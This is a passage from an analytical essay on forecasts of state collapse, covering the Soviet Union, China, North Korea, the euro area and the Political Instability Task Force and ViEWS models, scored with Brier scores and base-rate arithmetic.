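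Brzechczyn compares Collins with the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak, who predicted the end of socialism at about the same time but attributed it to the opposite cause. In Nowak's theory, rulers destroy independent social ties, but people slowly rebuild them through gossip, black markets and underground groups. Eventually they revolt. The rulers crush the revolt but make concessions to avoid another. Each new revolt has wider support, until the rulers make concessions instead of using repression. Poland's revolts of 1956, 1970, 1976 and 1980 and its negotiated change of government in 1989 fit this pattern well. Nowak gave no date, and he expected the monopoly on force to disappear eventually, which has not happened anywhere.

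Collins thought that Soviet surveillance and indoctrination worked and that separatist movements would become strong only after the centre broke down. Nowak thought that pressure from below would gradually weaken the centre. Both could cite 1989–91 as confirmation, and a single collapse is too little evidence to choose between them.

### Earlier false alarms

People predicted the end of the Soviet state from its beginning. In 1918 Lenin told his party that without a revolution in Germany "we are doomed". The German revolution failed, and his government survived. In 1920 Winston Churchill predicted that the Bolsheviks would fall, and he made a similar prediction in 1931.

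The most confident forecasts came in June 1941, when Germany invaded. The US War Department told President Roosevelt that the Germans would win in one to three months, and British analysts expected them to win in three to six weeks. These were professionals making short-range forecasts in their own field, and they had good evidence. Stalin had killed or imprisoned much of his officer corps, and the Red Army had recently struggled against the much smaller Finland.

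The forecasters underestimated how quickly the Soviet state could replace its losses. The German general staff had expected to face about 200 Soviet divisions but had counted 360 by August. In December the Red Army stopped the Germans outside Moscow. Most American aid arrived later, so the forecasts did little to prevent the collapse they predicted.

In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan argued that patient containment would lead to "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He imagined containing the Soviet Union for ten to fifteen years. It mellowed somewhat after Stalin died in 1953, but did not break up until 1991, 44 years after Kennan's prediction. Like Amalrik, Kennan had named two outcomes that were both fairly likely over a long enough period.

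Other forecasters changed their minds, including Zbigniew Brzezinski, who later became President Carter's national security adviser. By his own account, his 1950 master's thesis argued that the Soviet Union was a multinational empire and would break up. In 1969 he treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. In 1976 he wrote that social change would take at least several generations to alter Soviet politics significantly.

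In *The Grand Failure* (1989), published shortly before the Berlin Wall fell, Brzezinski described five possible futures for the Soviet Union. He called the collapse of the regime a "much more remote possibility" than renewed stagnation. He also gave a little more than a 50 per cent chance that some form of communism would still exist there in 2017, which gives a Brier score slightly worse than 0.25. Neither his thesis nor this book alone represents his record. He understood the Soviet Union's weakness for forty years but did not foresee the collapse two years before it happened.

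### The experts who expected stability

Most specialists did not expect a collapse. When scholars held a symposium on Garder's book in 1967, the Yale political scientist Frederick Barghoorn called it "the latest in a long line of apocalyptic predictions" and observed that successful political systems are tenacious. In 1983 Stephen Cohen of Princeton described the Soviet system as remarkably stable. After the collapse, The New York Review of Books quoted several experts who had been surprised, including Michael Mandelbaum, who asked how a state that was "troubled but stable only a few years before" could have come close to collapse.

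Barghoorn's attitude was reasonable. An expert who gave the Soviet Union a 2 per cent chance of ending in every year from 1923 to 1991 would have a better average Brier score (0.014) than one who said 10 per cent (0.022). But experts also need to raise their estimates when the danger grows, and few did so in 1988 or early 1989.

Scholars have offered several reasons for the failure to predict the Soviet collapse. *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, from International Affairs at LSE, reports that Michael Cox blames poor information, while Ted Hopf thinks the habits of the discipline kept scholars from asking the right questions. Collins's experience gives Hopf some support, since Hall (1998) recalls in *On collapse of USSR* that the specialists thought Collins "was nuts". Brzechczyn says Russian dissidents disliked any suggestion that the Soviet Union was weak, because it might make Americans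 less determined to oppose the country. He also suggests that specialists feared losing the subject they studied, but this is speculation.

The main dispute about information concerns the economy. Marc Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) describes the charge, by the historian Martin Malia and others, that Western economists had greatly overestimated Soviet performance and so misled everyone else. The CIA put Soviet output at a little over half of America's, while some émigré economists thought it was a third or less. Such an error matters for Collins's theory because it understates the burden of military spending. If military spending takes 15 per cent of an economy thought to be worth 100, and the economy is really worth 65, the true burden is 23 per cent.

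In 1977, the CIA published a report predicting that Soviet growth would slow markedly in the 1980s. Vladimir Kontorovich's claim that Western specialists had failed even to notice that growth was slowing is therefore wrong about the CIA.

### What the CIA wrote

For most of the 1980s, the CIA did not expect the Soviet Union to collapse. In 1982 Henry Rowen, who chaired the council that prepares the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates, told Congress that a sudden and lasting fall in Soviet output was not "even a remote possibility". In March 1986 a Senate committee asked Robert Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, how the agencies were preparing for change in the Soviet Union. He answered that he saw no hint of fundamental change and lacked the resources for idle speculation.

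The agency's analysts also had reason to keep such thoughts to themselves. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet office, told senators in December 1988 that he could never have published a study predicting the changes Gorbachev was then making, because people would have called for his head.

The CIA's view changed in 1989. In September its Soviet office warned that Gorbachev's reforms were likely to bring growing instability, and Gates, by then at the White House, helped set up a secret group to plan for a Soviet collapse. In their joint estimate that November, the intelligence agencies still judged that the regime would probably survive the next two years with its system in crisis but intact. The CIA's head of analysis dissented in the text, seeing a "significant chance" that Gorbachev would progressively lose control of events in that time, as happened within 21 months.

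The estimate of November 1990 gave close to even odds that the situation would deteriorate further over the next year without reaching anarchy. It gave anarchy, military intervention and a real improvement no more than one chance in five each. The attempted coup fell within the forecast period, and the Union dissolved shortly after that period ended.

In April 1991 the CIA's Soviet office wrote that economic crisis, demands for independence and anti-communist forces were breaking down the Soviet empire and its system of government. It also warned that hardliners might try to take control by force, as they tried to do four months later. In a joint estimate that June, US intelligence agencies expected the Communist Party to lose power within five years.

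Stansfield Turner, who had directed the CIA under President Carter, criticized the agency in *Foreign Affairs* in 1991 for "the enormity of this failure to forecast the magnitude of the Soviet crisis". He said he had never heard the CIA suggest that many Soviet citizens saw a growing, systemic economic problem. But he had left the agency in January 1981, and its estimates from Gorbachev's years were still secret when he wrote.

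By 1995 the government had declassified some of the CIA's assessments of the Soviet Union, and Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson used them to defend the agency in *The CIA Vindicated*, published in The National Interest. They noted that liberals and conservatives agreed on few things about the Cold War, and one was that the CIA had failed to predict the Soviet collapse.

Both sides are partly right because they are judging different lead times. Five or ten years ahead, the CIA's only useful forecast was of slower growth. It gave the president good warnings from the autumn of 1989 that the crisis might get out of control, and clear ones from the spring of 1991. Its forecasts therefore had little resolution for most of the decade before the collapse, but a good deal in the last two years. None of the five famous forecasters could have told the president in which year to prepare.

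### Counting the forecasts that failed

In 1995 the historian Walter Laqueur described the few people who had foreseen the collapse as largely accidental prophets, who had real insight into the regime's weaknesses but even more luck. Their later forecasts are one way to test this. Paul Goble, who had advised the State Department on the Soviet Union's non-Russian peoples, had trouble getting people to believe him until the country broke up, according to Gizmodo. He then forecast the collapse of Canada. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence in 1995, but Canada has not broken up.

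Collins went on to predict the collapse of capitalism, because he expected rising productivity to leave half or more of the workforce without jobs. He considered five ways of employing these people and found none adequate. Tsirel objects that Collins overlooked work that depends on personal contact, such as medicine, whose share of the American economy grew from 5 to 17.5 per cent in about fifty years. Tsirel regards this second forecast as a warning rather than a prediction. It is too early to judge whether the forecast is right, but it uses a different theory from the Soviet forecast, so even a success would not show that the geopolitical theory works.

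Another test is to apply one rule to every dated forecast. The study that Muehlhauser commissioned allowed a margin of 30 per cent, applied here to the time between the forecast and the predicted event. Todd's forecast passes, but the following all fail. Garder and Amalrik predicted the collapse too early. Garder gave the Soviet Union five years and it lasted 26, while Amalrik gave it fifteen and it lasted 22. Collins and Batra predicted it too late. Collins expected it in 30 to 50 years and it came after eleven, while Batra gave communism 22 years in 1978 and it lasted thirteen. The military forecasts of 1941 were too early by half a century.

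Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church, also came close. In 1972 he told followers in Paris that communism had begun in 1917, would peak after about sixty years and would be "altogether ruined" in its seventieth, fifteen years away. The Soviet Union lasted another nineteen years. A list of only the successful forecasts would include both a careful study of mortality data and Moon's prophecy based on round numbers, and readers couldn't tell from the dates which method was better.

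## Systems predicted to fall that survived: China, North Korea and the euro area

After communism fell in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union broke up, several forecasters expected China and North Korea to follow. Twenty years later, economists predicted the break-up of the euro area, the European countries that share a currency. All three have survived well past the predicted dates.

Some of these false alarms may be excusable, because the forecasters were right about some serious weaknesses and governments or central banks sometimes acted to prevent a collapse.

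### China's insolvent banks

Gordon Chang, an American lawyer, had lived and worked in China for almost 20 years when he published *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001). He gave the People's Republic "five years, perhaps ten, before it falls" (quoted in China-US Focus, 2015). In *Chang's Reply* (October 2001), he told his critics that collapse would come within a decade and maybe within five years. He allowed that the first leader after communism might come from the Communist Party itself, so even a fairly orderly end to party rule might have fulfilled his prediction.

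Chang argued that state banks had lent heavily to state firms that could not repay them, and that the government could not keep the economy growing for long by borrowing and spending. China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and he expected foreign competition to ruin its weak firms and banks. Unemployed workers would then join the protests that were already common. In the 2002 edition, Chang added that the party was about to change its leaders, which it had never done smoothly. He thought China's reforms might succeed if it had thirty years, so his forecast depended on how quickly the problems would get worse.

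The banks were as weak as Chang said. Xia (2020), in *Lessons from China's past banking bailouts*, reports that borrowers had stopped repaying 25 per cent of all bank loans by the end of 1997, according to official figures. Standard & Poor's thought the true share was about 40 per cent. The state later recovered only about 24 per cent of the value of bad loans. At that rate, a bank with 100 yuan of loans, 25 of them bad, would lose 19 yuan. The four largest banks had capital equal to about 3.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, so losses on this scale would have wiped it out several times over.

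A private bank in that position usually fails when depositors withdraw their money. But these banks belonged to the state, savers trusted its backing, and strict controls made it hard to move money abroad. This gave the government time to repair the banks. It gave the four banks 270 billion yuan of new capital in 1998, and over the next three years state-owned companies acquired 1.4 trillion yuan of their bad loans.

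This first attempt failed because the banks kept lending on political instructions. In 2002, 26.2 per cent of the big four's loans were still bad, according to Ma's *Sharing China's Bank Restructuring Bill* (2006), so Chang had good reason to doubt the repairs. A second attempt added capital from China's foreign currency reserves and brought in foreign shareholders. By Ma's figures, the share of bad loans had fallen to 10.5 per cent in 2005.

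Xia estimates that the rescue cost about 30 per cent of China's 1999 output. Fast growth made this affordable. The public debt left over from the rescue shrank from 11 per cent of output in 1999 to 0.9 per cent in 2018.

Chang was also wrong about trade. Lardy (2002) pointed out in *China and the WTO* that China had cut its average tariff by more than three-quarters before joining. State employment had already fallen by 34 million, almost a third, in four years, and private firms had become the main source of new jobs. Much of the pain Chang predicted had therefore already happened without bringing down the government. Chang had expected the benefits of membership to arrive too late, but China's exports grew about sevenfold between 2001 and 2011.

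The repairs began three years before the book came out, so it cannot have prompted them. Xia attributes them to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 and to the WTO negotiations, which gave the government a deadline for making its banks competitive. The prospect of WTO entry, which Chang expected to trigger the collapse, was thus one reason the government dealt with its most dangerous weakness.

The historian Jeffrey Wasserstrom argues in *The Autocrats' Learning Curve* that the party endured partly because its fall had seemed inevitable after 1989–91. Party researchers did study the Soviet collapse closely to avoid repeating it. But they had been doing so for years by 2001, so Chang could have allowed for it.

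In December 2011, Chang admitted that his prediction had been wrong. He said this was because China had evaded many of its WTO commitments and other countries had let it. That may be partly true, but his forecast had not depended on China keeping its promises. He then moved the date to 2012 and told readers to "bet on it". American Diplomacy's *Is China Cracking Up?* (2015) notes that he kept changing the timetable but not the prediction. If "bet on it" means a probability of 90 per cent, the 2012 forecast has a Brier score of 0.81.

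In 2016 Chang predicted a revolution but gave no year. When an interviewer asked him in 2022 for a date, he replied, "I've been wrong on that", according to Clay and Buck's *Gordon Chang Sees the End of China's Communist Party*. In May 2026 he was still describing grave problems, including a shrinking population and a military weakened by purges, though he also thought China had some strong advantages (Jekielek, 2026, *Gordon Chang Breaks Down Trump-Xi Summit and What's Next*). These problems may be as real as the bad loans were, but they are not enough to predict whether or when the party will fall.

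### North Korea's five years

The American political economist Nicholas Eberstadt published an article called "The Coming Collapse of North Korea" in June 1990. In 1995 he wrote that there was no reason to expect the reign of the new leader, Kim Jong Il, to be "either stable or long". North Korea had lost its Soviet subsidies, and a famine that began around then killed between 600,000 and a million people, by one estimate.

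Many American officials agreed with Eberstadt. In late 1996 John Deutch, the outgoing director of the CIA, told senators that within a few years North Korea would go to war, collapse or reunify with the South (Los Angeles Times' *Future of North Korea May Become Clinton's Biggest Foreign Policy Test*). Instead, the country carried on much as before. Even a sceptic, writing in the Los Angeles Times' *Pyongyang's Advantage*, imagined it muddling through for only "five or six more years".

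In 1997 the CIA convened a panel of former officials, retired officers and academics, including Eberstadt. The CIA's *Exploring the Implications of Alternative North Korean Endgames* (1998) records their discussions. The panelists' guesses about how long the country could last ranged from two to ten years, and most doubted it could last more than five. Industry was running at less than 15 per cent of capacity. The panel thought that only major reform could save the economy, and that Kim would refuse it because opening the country would threaten his rule.

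The panel also gave good reasons why North Korea might survive. Nobody seemed to be threatening Kim's control. China was determined to prevent a collapse, and South Korea feared the cost of absorbing the North. Private markets were replacing the state economy as the main source of food for many people. The panel identified most of what would keep the regime in power but gave it too little weight.

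The CIA's report says that it is not intended to predict the future. When the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, released the report in 2006, Wampler's *North Korea's Collapse?* (2006) summarized the panel as having concluded that North Korea "was likely to collapse within five years". This wording is firmer than the report's but broadly fair, since most of the panel expected the regime to fall and doubted that it would last more than five years.

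Kim Jong Il ruled until he died in December 2011, fourteen years after the panel met. His son Kim Jong Un succeeded him and built up a nuclear arsenal, and the family still rules in late 2026. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024, its fastest rate in eight years, helped by arms sales to Russia.

### Whether aid saved North Korea

In a 2004 essay for the Hoover Institution, Eberstadt suggested that North Korea's survival might be a case of "imminent, but averted, collapse", and compared it with that of the Ottoman Empire in March 1915. A British and French fleet tried to break through to Constantinople but turned back after mines sank three ships. Its admiral did not know that the defenders had almost run out of shells and that the government was preparing to flee. The empire survived until 1922, and outsiders learned only from Ottoman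 records and memoirs how close it had come to falling.

Eberstadt used other countries' trade figures to see how North Korea had paid for its survival. Its imports fell from nearly $3 billion in 1990 to under $1.2 billion in 1998, then rose above $2 billion by 2001. Exports recovered much less, so outside sources were financing the difference. China's share of this trade deficit did not grow. North Korea's deficit with all other countries rose from about $50 million in 1997 to more than $900 million in 2002.

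Some of this money came from selling weapons and drugs, but much of it was aid. The United States gave North Korea over $1 billion in food, fuel and medical supplies between 1996 and 2002. South Korea began a "Sunshine Policy" of reconciliation in 1998, and its officials secretly sent up to $500 million to the North before a summit in 2000.

By the panel's own figures, this aid could cover almost all of North Korea's grain shortage. The country harvested 2.9 million tonnes in 1997 and needed 4.5 million for minimal rations, a gap of 1.6 million. China had sent nearly 800,000 tonnes that year, and the World Food Programme planned to ask donors for another 700,000. The panel knew this and still doubted that the regime would last five years, so aid on that scale does not excuse the forecast.

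The later increase in outside support, which the panel had not expected, is a better excuse for its forecast. According to some panellists, North Korea needed only about $300 million more a year in hard currency for food and other essentials. Excluding China, the gap that outsiders were covering grew by nearly three times that amount in five years.

There is also evidence that fear of a collapse motivated some of the aid. Chinese officials said they gave minimum support to avoid the chaos that would follow a collapse, and the panel saw little alternative to small aid packages. The larger payments after 1998 also had other aims, including reconciliation and limits on North Korea's weapons.

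It is much less clear that North Korea would have collapsed without the extra aid. Kim's regime had already survived the worst of the famine when the aid began to increase. Eberstadt accepts that nobody will know how close the regime came to collapse until the archives in Pyongyang open. His forecast therefore still counts as a false alarm, though the aid is a plausible but unproven explanation for why it failed.

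Eberstadt responded to his mistake better than Chang did. In *The Method in North Korea's Madness* (2018), he wrote that he had "seriously underestimated" the country's resilience in the 1990s and that studying his own mistakes had led to his new analysis. He added that China took over when Western aid declined, and that its net shipments to the North rose from under $300 million in 2002 to more than $1.5 billion in 2008. North Korea later found support from Russia too.

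### The euro crisis

The euro crisis began in late 2009, when Greece revealed that its government was borrowing far more than it had reported. Greece, Ireland and Portugal needed rescue loans, and by 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy would need them too. Euro area countries cannot print their own money to pay their debts, so many economists expected at least one to leave.

Several forecasters gave probabilities, which is rare in predictions of collapse. The Centre for Economics and Business Research (CEBR) is a London consultancy, Nouriel Roubini is an economist known for warning of the 2008 financial crisis, and Willem Buiter and Ebrahim Rahbari worked for the bank Citigroup.

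| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBR | January 2012 | 60% that a country leaves in 2012 | 0.36 |
| CEBR | January 2012 | 99% that the euro breaks up within ten years | 0.98 |
| Roubini | January 2012 | 50% that the euro area breaks up in three to five years | 0.25 |
| Buiter and Rahbari | July 2012 | 90% that Greece leaves within 12 to 18 months | 0.81 |

The economist Paul Krugman gave no probability, but in May 2012 he wrote that Greece might leave the following month and that the wider crisis would play out in months, not years. Most of these forecasters counted one country's exit as a break-up, so their forecasts could have come true without anything close to a collapse. No country has left, and the euro area has grown from 17 members in early 2012 to 21 now.

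Investors were worried too. In July 2012, 73 per cent of those surveyed by the German firm Sentix expected at least one country to leave within a year. Spain was paying about 7.6 per cent interest on ten-year bonds, while Germany paid about 1.2 per cent. A rough estimate of the yearly risk is

chance of exit ≈ extra interest ÷ loss if the country leaves

If investors expected a 30 per cent loss if Spain replaced the euro with a weaker currency, the extra 6.4 percentage points of interest implied about a 21 per cent chance each year that it would do so. The true figure was probably lower, because part of the extra interest compensated investors for the risk that Spain would default without leaving the euro.

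Such fears can be self-fulfilling. Frightened investors demand higher interest, which makes a government less able to pay and frightens them further. Italy's public debt, for example, was about 120 per cent of its yearly output. At 4 per cent interest, the debt would cost 4.8 per cent of output a year, but at 7 per cent it would eventually cost 8.4 per cent.

On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB offered to buy unlimited amounts of short-term bonds from governments that accepted conditions on their policies. It never had to buy any under this programme. Once investors believed they could always find a buyer, they had less reason to sell, and interest rates fell.

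### When a failed forecast can be excused

A forecaster who says that action prevented a predicted collapse needs evidence that people with power acted because of the danger and did enough to change the result. The forecaster also needs evidence, apart from the forecast itself, that the danger existed before anyone acted, and must have had no good reason to expect the action.

There is very good evidence that Spain and Italy were in real danger and that the response worked. Bond prices show the danger. Draghi said in the same speech that high borrowing costs could come within the ECB's responsibilities, and a week later he referred directly to fears that the euro was reversible. Spain's interest rate fell to about 4 per cent by the end of 2013, even though its public debt and unemployment were both higher than when he spoke. An economic recovery therefore cannot explain the fall, and the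 pledge is the most likely cause.

The euro's survival is a clear example of a self-defeating warning. Investors signalled through bond prices that the euro might break up, the ECB responded, and the risk fell. The published forecasts identified the danger, but they probably mattered much less than the prices and can't be credited with preventing a breakup.

The evidence is weaker for Greece, the subject of Citigroup's forecast. Greece could no longer borrow from ordinary investors, so the ECB's offer did not directly help it. Greece stayed in the euro because other governments kept lending to it. The *Financial Times* reported in 2014 that European officials had secretly prepared a "Plan Z" for a Greek exit, and that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, decided to keep Greece in after considering how the damage might spread. This suggests that fear of a break-up changed policy. The danger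 was real, since Greece came close to leaving again in 2015.

The forecasters have most trouble showing that they could not have expected a rescue. A forecast of exit should already include the chance of one:

chance of exit = (chance of rescue × chance of exit with a rescue) + (chance of no rescue × chance of exit without one)

Suppose Greece had a 95 per cent chance of leaving without further help and a 15 per cent chance with it. If the chance of help was 50 per cent, the forecast of an exit should have been 55 per cent. A forecast of 90 per cent would have required the chance of help to be only about 6 per cent, but European governments had already rescued Greece twice, in 2010 and earlier in 2012. CEBR's 99 per cent is even harder to defend, because it allowed almost no chance of a successful rescue at any time in ten years.

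The change of policy is therefore a good defence of these economists' diagnosis, but not of probabilities as high as 90 or 99 per cent. Roubini wrote in 2013 that the risk of a break-up had fallen significantly but that its underlying causes remained, which is a fair account of what happened. Krugman later accepted that he had underestimated how determined European leaders were to keep the euro together.

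### Panarin's six Americas

In 1998 Igor Panarin, a Russian political scientist and former KGB officer, predicted that the United States would split into six parts in the middle of 2010. He expected mass immigration, economic decline and moral decay to cause a civil war. He also expected rich states to refuse to send money to Washington and foreign powers to intervene. The financial crisis of 2008 brought him worldwide attention, and late that year he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the chance of a break-up was 55 per cent.

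The American government spent heavily to contain the financial crisis, but there is no good evidence that this prevented a break-up. No state was preparing to secede or withhold its taxes, and investors were buying American government bonds for safety, whereas in 2012 they were selling Spain's. Panarin held to the idea after the date passed, saying in 2011 that the Occupy Wall Street protests showed a deepening split between Americans and their ruling elite.

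Panarin's forecast of 55 per cent has a Brier score of 0.30, much better than the 0.81 for Buiter and Rahbari's Citigroup forecast about Greece, even though they were describing a real crisis and his was imaginary.

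## Statistical models of state failure

Chang, Eberstadt and the euro forecasters each picked a system that looked weak and predicted its fall. A statistical model applies one rule to every country in every year, so anyone can count its misses and false alarms. The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of American academics and data analysts that the CIA has funded since 1994. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a version designed to identify countries two years before instability begins.

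### What the Task Force counted

The Task Force did not try to predict collapse as such, which is too rare for statistics. It predicted instability onsets, meaning the first year of any of these:

- a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths in total and 100 a year;
- an "adverse regime change", such as the collapse of central authority, a radical revolution, or a fall of six or more points within three years on a 21-point scale of democracy;
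- a genocide, or the mass killing of political opponents.

Events that overlapped or came less than five years apart counted as one episode. Peaceful transitions to democracy and Czechoslovakia's negotiated split in 1993 did not count.

Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes of political instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. The period contains about 7,500 country-years (one country in one year), so the base rate was 1.9 per cent. The list includes the Soviet Union in 1991 and the long disintegration of Somalia. It also includes countries that did not collapse, such as France in 1958, when the Fifth Republic replaced the Fourth, and the United Kingdom from 1971, because of the conflict in Northern Ireland.

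### How the model works

Goldstone and colleagues compared each country that became unstable with three similar countries that stayed stable, much as medical researchers studying a rare disease often compare each patient with a few similar healthy people. They left out new states and other cases without reliable data from two years earlier, which reduced the 141 episodes to 117. For each remaining onset, they drew three stable countries at random from the same region and year, giving 351 controls. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its condition in 1967 with that of three African countries that had no instability from 1965 to 1971. They repeated the draw twice to check that the results did not depend on which controls they picked.

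"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" (Goldstone et al., 2010) uses four predictors: regime type, infant mortality compared with the world average, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and severe state discrimination against a minority. The researchers had expected to need a complicated model, with different variables for different kinds of instability, but these four did as well as anything else they tried, including neural networks. Ethnic diversity, inflation and oil exports added nothing useful.

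Goldstone and colleagues used a new measure of regime type. Full autocracies have no real contest for power and suppress political participation. Full democracies have free elections and open, settled politics. Partial autocracies have one element of democracy without the other; for example, they may hold competitive elections but repress most political activity. Partial democracies choose their leaders in competitive elections but fall short of full democracy in some other way. The measure also separated partial democracies with "factionalism", in which polarised blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s, from those without it.

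The model multiplies a country's odds of an onset by a factor for each condition:

| Condition | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Partial autocracy | full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | full autocracy | 2.7 |
| Conflict in four or more neighbours | conflict in fewer | 22.0 |
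| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | low (25th percentile) | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination | none | 1.9 |

The odds of an onset are therefore about 243 times as high for a factional partial democracy with high infant mortality as for a full autocracy with low infant mortality (36.9 × 6.6). These factors are very uncertain because there were only 117 onsets. The factor for factionalism could plausibly be between 13.5 and 101, and the one for full democracy may be due to chance. Many people had predicted the fall of China and North Korea, but both were full autocracies, the safest type in the model.

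The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders judge factionalism partly by low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, so the model might be using early violence to predict later violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of violence and protest to the model, and the factor for factionalism hardly changed, which answers most of the objection. But coders who already knew that a country had later become unstable could still have been more likely to see factions there.

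### What 80 per cent accuracy means

The model gives every country a risk score and flags those above a cut-off. Goldstone and colleagues set the cut-off so that the model missed onsets and wrongly flagged controls at about the same rate. It flagged 80.3 per cent of the onsets and left 81.8 per cent of the controls unflagged. A rival set of variables, from James Fearon and David Laitin's well-known study of civil war, classified about 71 per cent of each correctly, although Goldstone and colleagues had the advantage of choosing their variables to fit these data.

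"Over 80 per cent accurate" sounds as if four out of five alarms are right. But the share of alarms that are right also depends on the base rate:

share right = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here h is the share of onsets that the model flags, f is the share of stable cases that it flags by mistake, and b is the base rate. With h at 80 per cent, f at 20 per cent and b at 1.9 per cent, 10,000 country-years divide up like this:

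| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 152 | 1,962 | 2,114 |
| Not flagged | 38 | 7,848 | 7,886 |
| Total | 190 | 9,810 | 10,000 |

Only 152 of the 2,114 alarms, or about 7 per cent, are right. Someone who never predicted instability would be correct in 98 per cent of country-years, compared with 80 per cent for the model. For half of its alarms to be right, the model could wrongly flag only about 1.5 per cent of stable country-years, instead of 20 per cent.

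This problem is hard to see in the matched sample because a quarter of the cases are onsets. There, the model flagged about 94 onsets and 64 controls, so 59 per cent of the cases it flagged were onsets. A chart in Goldstone (2008), *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, a report for policymakers, has the same problem. It shows that roughly 90 per cent of the countries in the sample with the highest tenth of risk scores had a crisis within two years. A policymaker could easily mistake that figure for the chance that any high-risk country will fall into crisis.

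Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model on every eligible country from 1995 to 2004, which gives a much better idea of that chance. For each year, they estimated the factors from earlier data only, then flagged the fifth of countries with the highest risk. The model caught 18 of the 21 onsets but raised 233 false alarms, so 7 per cent of its alarms were right, as the calculation predicts. The highest tenth of risk scores had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11 per cent.

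The result is impressive, but the test was only partly out-of-sample. Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four predictors and the regime categories using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets. The model flagged three of the remaining four.

Alarms would be right much less often as forecasts of actual collapse. If one onset in ten led to a collapse, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be followed by a collapse.

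### Why the list can still be useful

In the 1995–2004 test, the model flagged about 25 of roughly 125 countries each year. Onsets occurred in 7.2 per cent of flagged cases and 0.3 per cent of the others, so the risk was about 24 times as high in flagged countries. These flags would be very useful to a foreign ministry that can follow only 25 countries closely.

Whether a 7 per cent yearly chance of an onset in a flagged country justifies doing more depends on the cost. Suppose an onset does $10 billion of damage and an aid programme lowers the chance of one by a tenth. The programme then prevents about $72 million of expected damage a year in a flagged country, so it is worth funding if it costs less than that. The same calculation would not justify evacuating embassies in 25 countries every year.

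Many of the false alarms could also be counted as early warnings. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half the countries entering the highest tenth of risk would have an onset within five years, and nearly 70 per cent within ten. These estimates are consistent with the yearly risk of 11 per cent, which compounds to about 45 per cent over five years and 69 per cent over ten.

The model is much better at identifying fragile countries than at predicting the year in which they will break down, because infant mortality and political institutions usually change slowly. For the same reason, it was still 75 per cent accurate when Goldstone and colleagues used data from four years before an onset. Goldstone argues that in moderately unstable countries the outcome depends on triggers that no such model can predict, such as an assassination or a rigged election. He therefore recommends that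 country experts study the places the model identifies as fragile. The advice is sensible, but he also notes that experts rarely make predictions for dozens of countries at once, so it is hard to measure how much they improve the forecasts.

### Accuracy after 2004

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model over other periods and found that its accuracy varied substantially. Accuracy was highest in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for validation, and relatively poor in more recent years.

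Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 did not fully account for the decline. The uprisings were an obvious explanation because they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as far safer than factional democracies. But the researchers found similar problems in two other models, one that predicted non-violent uprisings, which Erica Chenoweth had co-written, and one that predicted armed conflict. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

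The model's accuracy may have peaked in the 1990s partly because its developers chose the predictors already knowing what had happened in that decade. The decade may also have suited a model that depends so heavily on regime type, since the end of the Cold War had left many countries partway between autocracy and democracy. In either case, success in one decade is weak evidence that a model will work in the next. Even a moderate loss of accuracy matters when the event is rare. If the model correctly classified 70 per cent of onsets and 70 per cent of stable cases, only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

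Forecasters can no longer run the 2010 model in its original form because nobody has updated its data on state-led discrimination since 2009, as Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*. They built a replacement from regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since a country's last instability. Their data covered 1976–2017 and had almost the same base rate, with 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years.

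Baillie and colleagues used a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over every possible cut-off. Their model for the year ahead scored 0.108, several times the score of about 0.02 expected from a random ranking, but on average about nine in ten of its alarms were false.

### Monthly forecasts of deaths in conflict

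The most prominent public system today is ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run together. Uppsala University's *VIEWS* describes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. The system predicts how many people will die in armed conflict, both by country and, in Africa and the Middle East, in grid cells about 55 kilometres across. Conflict deaths are an even less direct measure of collapse than the Task Force's target, because a state can survive a very deadly war. But new data arrive every month, so researchers can quickly check how accurate the forecasts are.

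They have also compared the forecasts with simple rules, which was rarely done with older predictions of collapse. The simplest rule is "no change", which assumes the latest level of violence will continue. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares this rule with the 2020 version of ViEWS and with HydraNet, a neural network that learns only from where and when past violence occurred. Both systems clearly beat the no-change rule on most measures, although the rule remained competitive on the Brier score. HydraNet also beat ViEWS on the main measure, without using political or economic data.

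The Task Force model shows why a simple rule can do well on the Brier score. A forecaster who gave every country a 1.9 per cent chance of an onset each year would score 0.0186. A forecaster who used the model, giving flagged countries 7.2 per cent and the others 0.5 per cent, would score 0.0179. The risk is about 15 times as high in flagged countries, but the score improves by only 4 per cent because nearly all of each forecaster's score comes from onsets that both thought unlikely.

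### The ViEWS prediction competition

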